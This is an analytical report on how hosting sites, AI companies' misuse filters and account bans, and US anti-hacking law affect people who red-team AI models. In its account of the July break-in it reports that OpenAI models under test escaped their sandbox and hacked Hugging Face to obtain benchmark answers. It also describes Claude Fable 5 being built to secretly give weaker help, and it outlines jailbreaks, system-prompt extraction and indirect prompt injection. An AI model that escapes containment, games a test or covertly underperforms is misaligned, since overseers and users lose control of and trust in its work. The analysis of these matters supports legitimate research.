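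A Hugging Face co-founder also cited the company's rule against impersonating people without their consent. But similar models of President Joe Biden's voice remained online, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. The difference looked political because China had recently blocked Hugging Face, but perhaps nobody had complained about the Biden models. A host that acts mainly on complaints gives the most influence to whoever complains most persistently, which may be a government. GitHub faced a similar demand in 2021, when a Beijing industry association objected to programs that imitated Xi's speech. Gorwa and Veale could still open many of them from Europe two years later, so GitHub had apparently not removed those worldwide.

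The case closest to safety research came in early October 2026, when Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese open-weight model. Its publisher, an account called Audnai, had described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber." Hugging Face left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai, behind a page where visitors had to accept conditions. Audnai said this model refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Hugging Face also left up other publishers' models with names that advertised attacks, including a version of DeepSeek-4.1 called "Cybersecurity-Unleashed." It did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

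Nobody outside the company knows whether the model was removed because of its name. Someone may have complained about it, or staff may have had evidence of misuse that they did not share. If the name was the reason, Audnai could have kept the model up by choosing a vaguer name. Such a rule would penalize honesty, because a security firm that says its model is for authorized attacks would run a greater risk of removal than a criminal who calls the same model "unrestricted." GitHub gives people the opposite incentive by advising them to label harmful research clearly.

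### Closing a forum

Forums have a different problem, because they host conversations about attacks. In December 2025, Reddit closed a forum where users exchanged jailbreaks. A jailbreak posted in public reaches people who want to misuse a model, but also the company that can block it and researchers who study why it works. Deleting only the worst posts would leave a record of which safeguards had failed, while closing the whole forum removes every post and affects members who broke no rule. The case for closure is that moderators may be unable to keep up with posts meant mainly to defeat safeguards, and that a busy public forum makes jailbreaks easy for beginners to find. After a closure, committed users can move to private groups, where developers and researchers will learn less from them.

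### Pressure from payment companies, politicians and owners

Outsiders sometimes shape a host's rules. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. When an artist known as SamDoesArts objected to a model that imitated his style, the company kept it online and announced a contest for the best imitation. In mid-2023, perhaps partly to reassure investors, Civitai adopted fuller rules that allowed models of real people but banned sexual images of them. A human moderator would check new images made with such a model, but apparently only if the uploader had marked the model as depicting a real person. Gorwa and Veale doubted that anyone planning abuse would do so.

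Payment processors had more success than the artist. Their pressure led Civitai to ban models of real people in 2025. They don't have to show that a particular model broke the law or harmed anyone, because a site that can't take payments may not survive. The new rule was also much easier to enforce than the old one, since moderators no longer had to work out what users would do with a model. But it covered satire and fan art as well as abuse, and a researcher building a deepfake detector would lose the same models as a harasser. Some users who saved the banned models shared software that moved them to Hugging Face in batches, according to 404 Media.

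Politicians can apply pressure without passing a law. After the reports about apps that undress people in pictures, Senator Hassan wrote to Hugging Face on July 30, 2026, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee. She asked the company to say by August 20 how it reviews such apps before they become public, how many it has identified and removed, whether it has tried to filter prompts, and how a victim can report an app. These are reasonable questions about a serious harm, and the answers could show whether the company's complaint system works for victims. But she did not ask about mistaken removals. A company that expects politicians to count only the harmful apps it missed has a reason to remove doubtful ones, including a researcher's test app.

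Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and an investor in Hugging Face since 2023, has announced that it will acquire the company, and Stokel-Walker already referred to the purchase as a fact in November 2026. Nvidia profits when people run models, so it has a reason to keep a large and varied supply online, but it also has more to lose from a scandal than a small company does. When GitHub removed Jang's exploit for a Microsoft product after Microsoft had bought the site, critics suspected self-interest, whether or not Microsoft had any part in the decision. Researchers who publish attacks on Nvidia's software may have the same suspicion about removals from Hugging Face.

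### Does inconsistency deter researchers more than strictness?

A strict rule that everyone understands blocks a known set of projects. If Hugging Face banned all working malware and enforced the ban consistently, a researcher could leave out the harmful part, describe the attack in a paper, or publish on GitHub. An unpredictable rule can also discourage people whose work only resembles what it forbids, because they can't tell whether the rule covers it.

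On Hugging Face, though, inconsistent enforcement has mostly favored people who upload risky models. Thousands of abliterated models have stayed up, so anyone may reasonably conclude that a single upload is unlikely to cause trouble. If the company enforced its malicious code clause strictly, without an exception for research, it would probably remove many models that researchers use to study refusals or build defenses. That would do more damage than today's uneven enforcement.

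A researcher who learns why Hugging Face took down the GLM-5.3 variant can change her own model's name, description or abilities accordingly. If Hugging Face gives no reason, she can't tell which of these matters, and a cautious researcher may change all three. Hugging Face could reduce this uncertainty without tolerating more misuse by publishing a sentence or two explaining each removal.

There is little evidence for any of this. The most direct comes from the 2021 protests against GitHub, but researchers objected both to the loss of useful code and to what some saw as favoritism toward Microsoft, so we can't tell how much of their anger was about strictness and how much was about inconsistency. Pledges to leave the site also don't show that anyone abandoned research. GitHub's response is more informative. The company kept the power to remove code during an attack but specified when it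 would do so, which suggests it thought uncertainty was a large part of the problem.

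## What happens when an AI company's misuse filters flag a researcher?

An AI company can respond to a flagged request by refusing it, passing it to a weaker model, warning the customer or closing the account. Red teamers are more likely than other customers to get these responses because they write the kind of prompts that misuse filters are meant to catch. Two disputes in 2026 were about refusals and weaker answers. In June, Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5 to give worse help with some AI development work without telling the user. In July, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate a break-in.

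### What the terms forbid

On January 15, 2026, the social network X, which offers its users the chatbot Grok, began to forbid "jailbreaking," "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls. Users who break the rule could lose their accounts, according to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site. Prompt engineering usually means wording a request carefully, and prompt injection means slipping instructions into text that a model reads. As PiunikaWeb describes it, the rule applies when people use these methods to try to get past a safeguard, as red teamers do, regardless of what they plan to do with the answer.

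X did little to draw attention to the change. Its summary for users, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" but not jailbreaking. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator pointed out the new wording.

People who use Grok through its own website or app agree to different terms, written by its developer, SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service - Consumer* (2026), last updated on October 27, forbids "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities" and anything else that breaks a separate acceptable use policy. An earlier version listed acts such as "manipulating" or "reverse engineering" the service and using its output to build competing models. Businesses and developers have a third set of terms. A tester who sends Grok the same jailbreak through X, the Grok app and the API may therefore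 be under three sets of rules.

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), which describes Fable 5's abilities and safeguards. This rule protects Anthropic's business as well as the public, and it could affect people who build open models for research.

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others already prohibited many standard red-teaming methods, including jailbreaks, in their terms. Anti-hacking law determines whether a customer who breaks those terms may also have committed a crime.

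### From a flagged request to a closed account

Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they may also run separate filters that check the prompt before the model receives it or the answer before the user sees it. Longpre and colleagues note that an outsider often can't tell which of these stopped a request. A red teamer can therefore think the model refused when a filter blocked the request, and the flaw she was looking for may still be there for anyone who gets past the filter.

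Fable 5 is an example of how much a model and its filters can differ. In Anthropic's tests, the model very rarely refused harmless requests in the areas the company's usage policy covers. But Anthropic also put classifiers in front of the model to detect four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, the same model without some of these filters, only to approved users.

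When a filter flags a prompt in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model (Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out) answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. API customers normally get a refusal with a category that gives the reason, but they can choose to have the older model answer automatically.

The notice includes a warning that the filters "may flag safe, normal content as well." One reporter received it after asking how misinformation about cancer spreads online, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). Security expert Matt Suiche found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch and concluded that the filter "seems to be keyword based," according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits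 on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

Anthropic did this knowingly. It put robustness and coverage first so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and promised to make the filters more precise later. It also had reason to accept many false alarms, because it could lose a whole product over one missed attack. Later in June, the US government used export controls to block distribution of the model after reports of a jailbreak (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

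The filters also hindered model evaluators. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. A score that mixes answers from two models reflects what a customer would get, but it doesn't show what Fable 5 itself can do, which evaluators need to know to assess its most dangerous abilities.

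An account ban has much wider effects than a refusal. SpaceXSI can suspend or delete a researcher's account without notice if it decides, "at our sole discretion," that she broke its rules or that her use could harm someone. She gets no refund unless the law requires one, and under the terms, anyone the company has removed may not use the service again. She can appeal by email, but the appeals clause includes no deadline for an answer or description of how the company will decide. If the answer takes two months, even a successful appeal will come too late for a paper due in three weeks.

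By early 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research, with the most suspensions at Midjourney. An artist who showed that Midjourney reproduced existing work lost his subscription fee with each suspension, and his losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account was difficult because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. The company's terms at the time warned anyone whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

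To protect the other researchers, Longpre and colleagues withheld most details of their cases, so readers can't tell whether those suspensions were mistakes or how many of the researchers recovered their accounts. The cases show that four companies suspended researchers, but not how often. Longpre and colleagues also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, even though many researchers were hesitant to test its models.

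A comparison of seven AI companies found evidence of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney also had the most known suspensions, so an appeals process is not enough to protect researchers.

### A filter that is right 99.86 percent of the time

A misuse filter can make very few mistakes overall and still flag most red teamers, because red teamers are such a small share of customers. Consider a hypothetical company with a million ordinary customers, 1,000 attackers and 500 red teamers. Its filter flags 0.1% of ordinary customers, 90% of attackers and 60% of red teamers, because red teamers' prompts resemble those of attackers.

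| Group (invented figures) | People | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Attackers | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Red teamers | 500 | 300 | 60% |

The filter wrongly flags 1,300 people and misses 100 attackers. With 1,400 errors among 1,001,500 customers, its accuracy is about 99.86 percent. That would fall only to 99.84 percent if it flagged every red teamer and rise to 99.89 percent if it flagged none of them. A manager who tracked only accuracy would therefore hardly notice a change in how the filter treats red teamers.

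Human review can help ordinary customers much more than red teamers. Suppose staff look at all 2,200 flagged accounts before closing any. They clear 950 of the 1,000 ordinary customers, whose other conversations are plainly harmless, but only 150 of the 300 red teamers, whose conversations are full of attacks. They close the accounts of all 900 attackers, 150 red teamers and 50 ordinary customers. The company could truthfully announce that more than four in five of the accounts it closed belonged to attackers, even though 30 percent of all red teamers would have lost their accounts, compared with 0.005 percent of all ordinary customers.

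A less sensitive filter would flag fewer red teamers but miss more attackers. Suppose the company adjusts its filter so that it flags 100 red teamers instead of 300 and catches 600 attackers instead of 900. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the 300 additional missed attackers do and how much the 200 red teamers who are no longer flagged discover. The right sensitivity is probably very different for a bioweapons filter than for a spam filter.

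Red teamers also send many more suspicious prompts than other people. If each of 200 prompts had an independent 1 percent chance of setting off the filter, the chance of at least one flag would be about 87 percent. Similar prompts tend to pass or fail together, so the true chance would be lower. But a company that suspends people after a fixed number of flags will still suspend a thorough tester sooner than a careless one.

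Measured refusal rates are similarly uneven. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analyzed 2,390 exchanges with language models from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the students' requests had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused outright in 12.2 percent of the exchanges. The refusal rate was zero for analyzing logs, 34.3 percent for analyzing malware and 43.8 percent for strengthening a system against attack.

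Wording explained much of the difference. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a prompt contained terms such as "exploit," "payload" or "bypass." Students who explained that they had permission seem to have made refusals more likely. When the researchers removed such explanations from prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Campbell interprets this to mean that the models treated a claim of permission as a sign that the task was dangerous. There is some reason to discount such claims, because an attacker can type the same sentence.

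Campbell's study included no attackers, so it can't show how much protection the refusals provided. A model that helped everyone would have had a perfect score. Prompts with words like "exploit" may also have asked for riskier things on average. But the figures are still evidence against relying on vocabulary, since an attacker can learn to avoid suspicious words more easily than a defender can remove them from a log.

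### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its 319-page system card disclosed that the model would be less effective at "frontier LLM development," meaning work on the most advanced language models. Examples included building systems for a model's initial training and designing specialized chips. Users would see when the cybersecurity or biology filters had flagged them, but these new limits would "not be visible to the user." *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

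Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well. Anthropic named three ways to weaken its answers: rewriting the user's prompt, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works), or using a version of the model given a little extra training to change its behavior. A developer who received a poor answer could not have known whether the problem was too hard for the model or Anthropic had held the model back.

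The company said it limited this kind of help because such help could speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards." It admitted that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that the terms alone would mostly restrain people who follow rules, while filters would also stop those most willing to break them.

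Anthropic gave a separate reason for hiding the safeguard. Anyone who can see when a safeguard responds can experiment until it no longer does, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time to build. Anthropic believed it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces this explanation and the company's apology.

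Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. These numbers have the same weakness as the 99.86 percent in the invented example, because they compare a small group with everyone else. If work on frontier models made up 0.06 percent of traffic, the limits would have affected half of it.

The objections began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling." Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research. He thought the policy would give Anthropic more power over the frontier without slowing it down. Howard and Anthropic disagree about whether the world is safer when a developer that takes precautions stays ahead of its rivals, or when no developer gets far ahead. Dean Ball,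 a former White House adviser, thought the episode would strengthen people who regard AI safety as an excuse for monopoly.

Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, warned that the model would fail people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The hidden limits probably would not have affected many of them, because few medical researchers build the infrastructure for training large language models. Anthropic's visible biology filter was more likely to interfere with their work, as it did with the reporter's question about cancer misinformation.

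Some critics of the secrecy did not object to the limits themselves. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls the original approach a "serious mistake" but considers Anthropic's reasons for keeping rivals from using the model legitimate, even if they were partly commercial. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert says he had expected the company to restrict AI research eventually, and that he lost more trust over the hidden manipulation than he would have over an open restriction.

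Lambert had good reason to make that distinction. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets bad advice may spend a week on it, or abandon a good idea because the experiment failed. The danger is greater for people who test models. AI companies themselves track the risk that a model will greatly speed up AI development. An outsider who measured Fable 5's ability to do this would have been testing a deliberately weakened model, and might have reported that it was less capable, and so less worrying, than it really was.

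By June 11, Anthropic had apologized and rewritten the passage. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told reporters. The company kept the restriction, but Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and users would see a notice each time. API customers would get a reason for the refusal. By Mowshowitz's count, the correction came less than 48 hours after the mistake.

Anthropic warned that the change might bring more false positives while it adjusted the filters. One reader complained under Lambert's article that a question about an obscure 2012 paper had triggered the filters. Researchers still have reason to prefer the new arrangement, because a hidden false alarm can spoil a study, whereas a visible one loses them only one request.

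### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

The July break-in at Hugging Face began with a safety test at OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. To measure their full abilities, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and had switched off the filters it uses with customers.

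The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, only a program that fetched software packages from outside. The models found a previously unknown flaw in this program and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and used stolen passwords and other previously unknown flaws to break in and get them. The models had gone to extreme lengths to do well on the test, and OpenAI found no sign of a wider aim.

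The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected it. The company announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later.

By then Hugging Face's staff had already had to identify the real damage from an attack log of more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed. The log was also full of the models' commentary to themselves and leftover test code that looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an attacker's presence on a computer. The staff ended up rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies, according to an article for SANS, a security training organization, by Rob T. Lee, a security expert who co-wrote a study of the incident.

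Language models are well suited to reading a log of this size, but the filters on Anthropic's Opus and Fable models blocked the staff's first attempt. In a later report quoted by Forlini, Hugging Face wrote that the models "refused a large part of that work." The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face thought that was worth doing even without the refusals.

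Hugging Face explained that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The case was hard because an attacker with a copy of the same log could have asked a model which steps had failed and how to improve them. Campbell's results suggest that an explanation from the staff might not have helped and could even have made a refusal more likely.

OpenAI could safely assume that its own testers were not criminals, so it switched the filters off for them, although the test then went badly wrong. Anthropic's filters had no comparable information about Hugging Face. To solve this problem, AI companies need a way to establish who a customer is before an emergency. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program for approved security users. Lee doubts that defenders should depend on such arrangements and writes that their fallback should be a tested model.

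David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, drew a broader conclusion, saying he saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue." This is persuasive for a task like reading a log, where attackers and defenders can both download a model that does it well. It is less persuasive for hacking abilities that only the strongest commercial models have, because refusals can still keep those abilities from attackers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised open models for letting his staff work "without asking anyone's permission." His company's business depends on such models, but his staff had also just needed one for their work.

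Both episodes show blocking more clearly than deterrence. Hugging Face's staff sent their requests and got refusals, and Fable 5's critics complained in public under their own names. There are a few hints that others held back. Delangue told Forlini that during an attack, defenders can't risk "getting your account flagged." A researcher working on language models for genomics commented under Lambert's article that they "won't even try to talk to Fable." According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators kept their private test questions away from Fable 5 because Anthropic would store them for 30 days. Only Delangue's remark is about a penalty. The genomics researcher seems to have expected refusals, and the evaluators probably wanted to keep their questions secret.

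## Can anti-hacking law reach someone who tests an AI model?

In the United States, someone who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot through her own account probably does not commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, although courts have given little guidance. Her risk under the Act is much greater if she continues after the company has told her to stop.

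### What the CFAA forbids

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to deal with "the technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files." *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes that aim and treats the act as a warning against sweeping laws about new technology. The act's main prohibition at first protected only certain financial information. It now covers at least every computer that connects to the internet, including the servers that run ChatGPT and Claude.

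A person breaks this rule if she intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access," and obtains information by doing so. Someone who logs in with a stolen password has no authorization at all. An employee who logs in properly but then opens payroll files that are off limits to her account has exceeded her authorized access. Good motives are not a defense. According to *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 analysis by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar of how the law applies to attacks on chatbots, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person meant to get in, but not that she meant any harm.

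A separate rule forbids knowingly sending a program, information, code or a command and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorization. Damage means any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system, so a customer who is allowed to log in can still break this rule by crashing the service.

Federal prosecutors can bring charges, and the penalties for unauthorized access range from a fine to ten years in prison. Anyone who suffers damage or loss can also sue, though the loss must usually be at least $5,000. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, and an AI company could easily spend $5,000 on a few days of engineers' time. *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) examines whether a company can count the cost of fixing a flaw that a researcher reported as loss. The company would have had to fix the flaw no matter who found it, which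 is a good reason not to make the researcher pay for the fix.

### Three cases about breaking a website's rules

Courts used to disagree about whether breaking a website's terms of service could be a federal crime. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, counted four regional appeals courts that read "exceeds authorized access" broadly enough to include using a computer for a purpose its owner had forbidden. Three others applied the phrase only if the user got around a technical barrier, so the same test could have been lawful in California and a crime in Texas.

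In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminated against some applicants. They planned to create fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited, and sued the government because they feared prosecution. Their fear had some basis, since Justice Department testimony indicated that it could prosecute people for violating a site's terms even when the harm was trivial. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., concluded that the planned research would not be a crime under the CFAA. But other courts do not have to follow a trial court's decision, and this one concerned criminal charges, not lawsuits by the websites.

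The Supreme Court settled much of the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In an FBI sting, Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a license plate in a police database for about $5,000. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and he received an 18-month prison sentence.

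The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, "such as files, folders, or databases." The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. Van Buren was allowed to open the database, so his corrupt motive did not matter under this law. The majority reasoned that if breaking any computer policy were enough, millions of people would be criminals, including employees who read the news at work and people who embellish their dating profiles.

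In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Court declined to decide whether only technical limits can close off access, or whether a contract or policy can do so too. Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found this confusing because he thought the ruling had just answered that question. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* also concludes that the Court did not fully resolve the old split. A company could still argue that its terms close off part of a service completely, although that argument fits badly with the Court's concern for ordinary users.

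The company hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about their staff. LinkedIn demanded in 2017 that it stop, and hiQ went to court for permission to continue. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, held that hiQ was probably not violating the CFAA because LinkedIn had not put the profiles behind a password. The legal scholar Sacharoff called the decision a "bombshell." The Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion in 2022, after *Van Buren*.

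Both hiQ rulings were preliminary judgments about what was likely, not final verdicts. A trial court later found that hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn. The case also helps AI testers less than it helps people who collect public web pages, because most commercial models require an account.

### How the cases apply to attacks on AI

Siva Kumar and colleagues worked through eight kinds of attack on machine-learning systems a year before *Van Buren*. They assumed that the tester was a legitimate customer whose contract resembled Google's terms for developers. These are their conclusions for five of the attacks:

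| What the tester does | Exceeds access, narrow reading | Exceeds access, broad reading | Breaks the damage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | No | No | No |
| Builds a copy of the model from its answers | No | Possible | No |
| Works out whether a record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Makes the model do a task it was not built for | No | Yes | Yes |
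| Corrupts the data the model learns from | No | Possible | Yes |

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and in *Van Buren* it largely did. Most of the answers in the broad column are therefore less worrying, but the ruling did not change the damage rule. The answer in the first row might also be different today under a broad reading, because the contract they used did not forbid tricking the model, while many AI companies' terms now prohibit jailbreaks.

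A jailbreak could belong in either the first row or the fourth. A tester who talks a chatbot into writing a scam email has both altered an input to get an answer the company did not want and made the model do something it was not meant to do. In their later paper, Albert and colleagues pay more attention to whether an attack disrupts the service or changes what other customers receive. That is a better test, because otherwise even asking a customer-service bot for a poem could count as damage.

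### Jailbreaking through one's own account

The company's software filters a customer's prompt and usually adds its own instructions before passing it to the model. After *Van Buren*, it matters whether the text box, the filters, these instructions and the model are separate "areas" of a computer, as folders are. Albert and colleagues found support in the opinion for two answers.

Some passages describe exceeding access as entering a forbidden part of the system. A jailbreaker doesn't do this, because she uses only the text box she has paid to use. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. Other passages describe the offense as obtaining off-limits information, without mentioning entry. Under that description, a prosecutor could argue that the filter marked the answer as off limits and she obtained it anyway.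 Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not certain.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) finds it "a stretch" to treat jailbreaking a chatbot as hacking. In its example, a chatbot refuses to write a password-cracking tool, so the user asks for a sample of a forbidden tool to show a cybersecurity class. He has not faked a password or broken through any code. For an ordinary jailbreak, this is the more convincing view. The company invites all its customers to send prompts to the model, so the model can hardly be off limits to them. And if a tester gets the model to write a scam email, the model creates that text on request, so the tester has not opened a restricted file.

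AI companies have sometimes described such prompts as hacking. In 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, arguing that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms. OpenAI was defending itself and did not bring a CFAA claim, but a researcher may reasonably wonder whether the company would call her work hacking too.

The damage rule matters more if a jailbreak affects other people. In a case about a labor union that flooded a homebuilder with calls and emails, an appeals court held that a transmission causes damage if it reduces the owner's ability to use its system. An automated test that sends enough prompts to slow a chatbot for other customers might meet that definition, but a single forbidden answer shown only to the tester would not.

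A tester accused of causing damage with a plain English prompt could also raise a free speech defense under the First Amendment. Albert and colleagues doubt that a damage claim over a prompt such as "Ignore your instructions" would survive that defense. But courts allow more regulation of computer code than of other speech because code makes machines act, and a judge could decide that a prompt does too.

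Anti-hacking law matters little to someone who jailbreaks an open-weight model on her own computer. As *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* points out, the developer has already given her the whole model, so she has no access barrier to bypass, even if she retrains it to remove its safeguards.

### Extracting hidden instructions

A system prompt is the set of instructions a company gives its model. It might tell a shopping assistant which products to recommend and which subjects to avoid. Companies usually keep this text secret, partly so that competitors cannot copy it. Researchers want to read it because it can explain a model's behavior or reveal a careless safeguard, and they can sometimes get the model to repeat it.

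The case for liability is stronger for extracting a system prompt than for an ordinary jailbreak. A system prompt is existing text that the company deliberately withholds, so it resembles a confidential file much more than a scam email newly written by the model does. Albert and colleagues note that people often compare such attacks to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form and gets back records the site should not have released. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection illegal under the CFAA.

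But the comparison is imperfect, because SQL injection gets around firm rules that a database can have about which records each user may read. A language model receives the company's instructions and the customer's message together as one stretch of text, and only its training makes it keep part of that text secret. The tester can therefore argue that the company never built a gate restricting access to the text. Her argument would be weaker if a separate filter blocked the text and she got around it by having the model translate the text into another language.

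Even if the company's secret leaks, the tester has probably not broken the damage rule. Courts have generally held that disclosing information is not damage if the system still works as before.

Whether the law reaches a tester also depends on what the model outputs. Some researchers have made models repeat passages from their training data, including personal details. If a tester's prompt instead returned another customer's saved conversations, she would be much closer to conduct the law clearly covers, because companies use code to separate customers' accounts. A tester who unexpectedly sees such data would be wise to stop rather than collect more examples to strengthen her paper.

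### Planting instructions for a model to find

Many AI assistants read web pages and emails for their users. A tester can hide an instruction on a web page, perhaps in white text on a white background, for any visiting assistant to ignore its user and do something else. This is called indirect prompt injection. It is one of the more serious weaknesses of AI agents because the user may never see the instruction.

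The law is hard to apply because an unsuspecting user, not the tester, opens the assistant and sends it a message, without meaning to access anything forbidden. Albert and colleagues think this makes liability for unauthorized access less likely. A prosecutor could argue that the tester used the user as a tool, but Albert and colleagues call that theory novel and are not sure a court would accept it.

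In 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in another case that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the CFAA, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). A court would still have to decide which person is responsible when one sets up an agent and another hijacks it with a hidden instruction. The hijacker seems the better candidate, because only she intended what happened.

The damage rule is a greater danger. It applies to anyone who knowingly "causes" a harmful transmission, and a court has applied it to a company that placed cookies, small tracking files, on people's computers. If a tester planted an instruction that made strangers' AI assistants delete files, she could not easily claim the result was an accident. The same is true if she planted text where she expected a developer to collect training data, and the text corrupted the finished model for everyone.

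The tester can avoid most of this risk by using her own web page, her own account and an assistant that holds only invented data. If she posts the text on someone else's site to see who falls for it, she involves people who never agreed to take part. She also needs permission to post it there, and breaking into the site to post it would be ordinary hacking.

Publishing an attack method is legally safer than using it on other people's systems. In 2008, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a conference talk on how to ride Boston's subway for free. The transit authority argued that the talk itself would be a harmful transmission under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A judge suggested that this reading was too broad, but the parties settled before he issued a written opinion.

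### Testing after a ban

Once a company has clearly withdrawn a tester's permission, she may be an outsider without authorized access rather than a customer who misuses her access. Albert and colleagues consider this the clearest case for liability. The content of her prompts would then hardly matter, because even a question about the weather could count as obtaining information without authorization.

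Under *9-48.000*, the part of the Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors that covers the CFAA, prosecutors will not rely on terms of service that say a user loses her right to access the moment she breaks a rule. But if the company later revokes her permission expressly, for instance in an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter that she receives and understands, the department will consider her unauthorized from then on.

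In 2016, the Ninth Circuit similarly held that Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's Facebook data with their consent, broke the law by continuing after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter too, but hiQ was reading pages that anyone could open without logging in. A chatbot that requires an account is more like Facebook in this respect. If a company let anyone use its chatbot without logging in, a banned tester could make hiQ's argument.

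This puts people who lose an account by mistake at legal risk if they open another. The artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended opened new accounts to continue. A researcher in that position may think that a filter closed her account in error and that opening a second account does no harm. If the suspension notice told her plainly that she could not come back, the second account could turn a dispute over terms of service into a possible crime. A vague automated notice is weaker evidence, since prosecutors must prove that she knew the facts that made her access unauthorized.

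### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department announced its current charging policy, for the first time directing federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The work must be done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and must use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. The department says that someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

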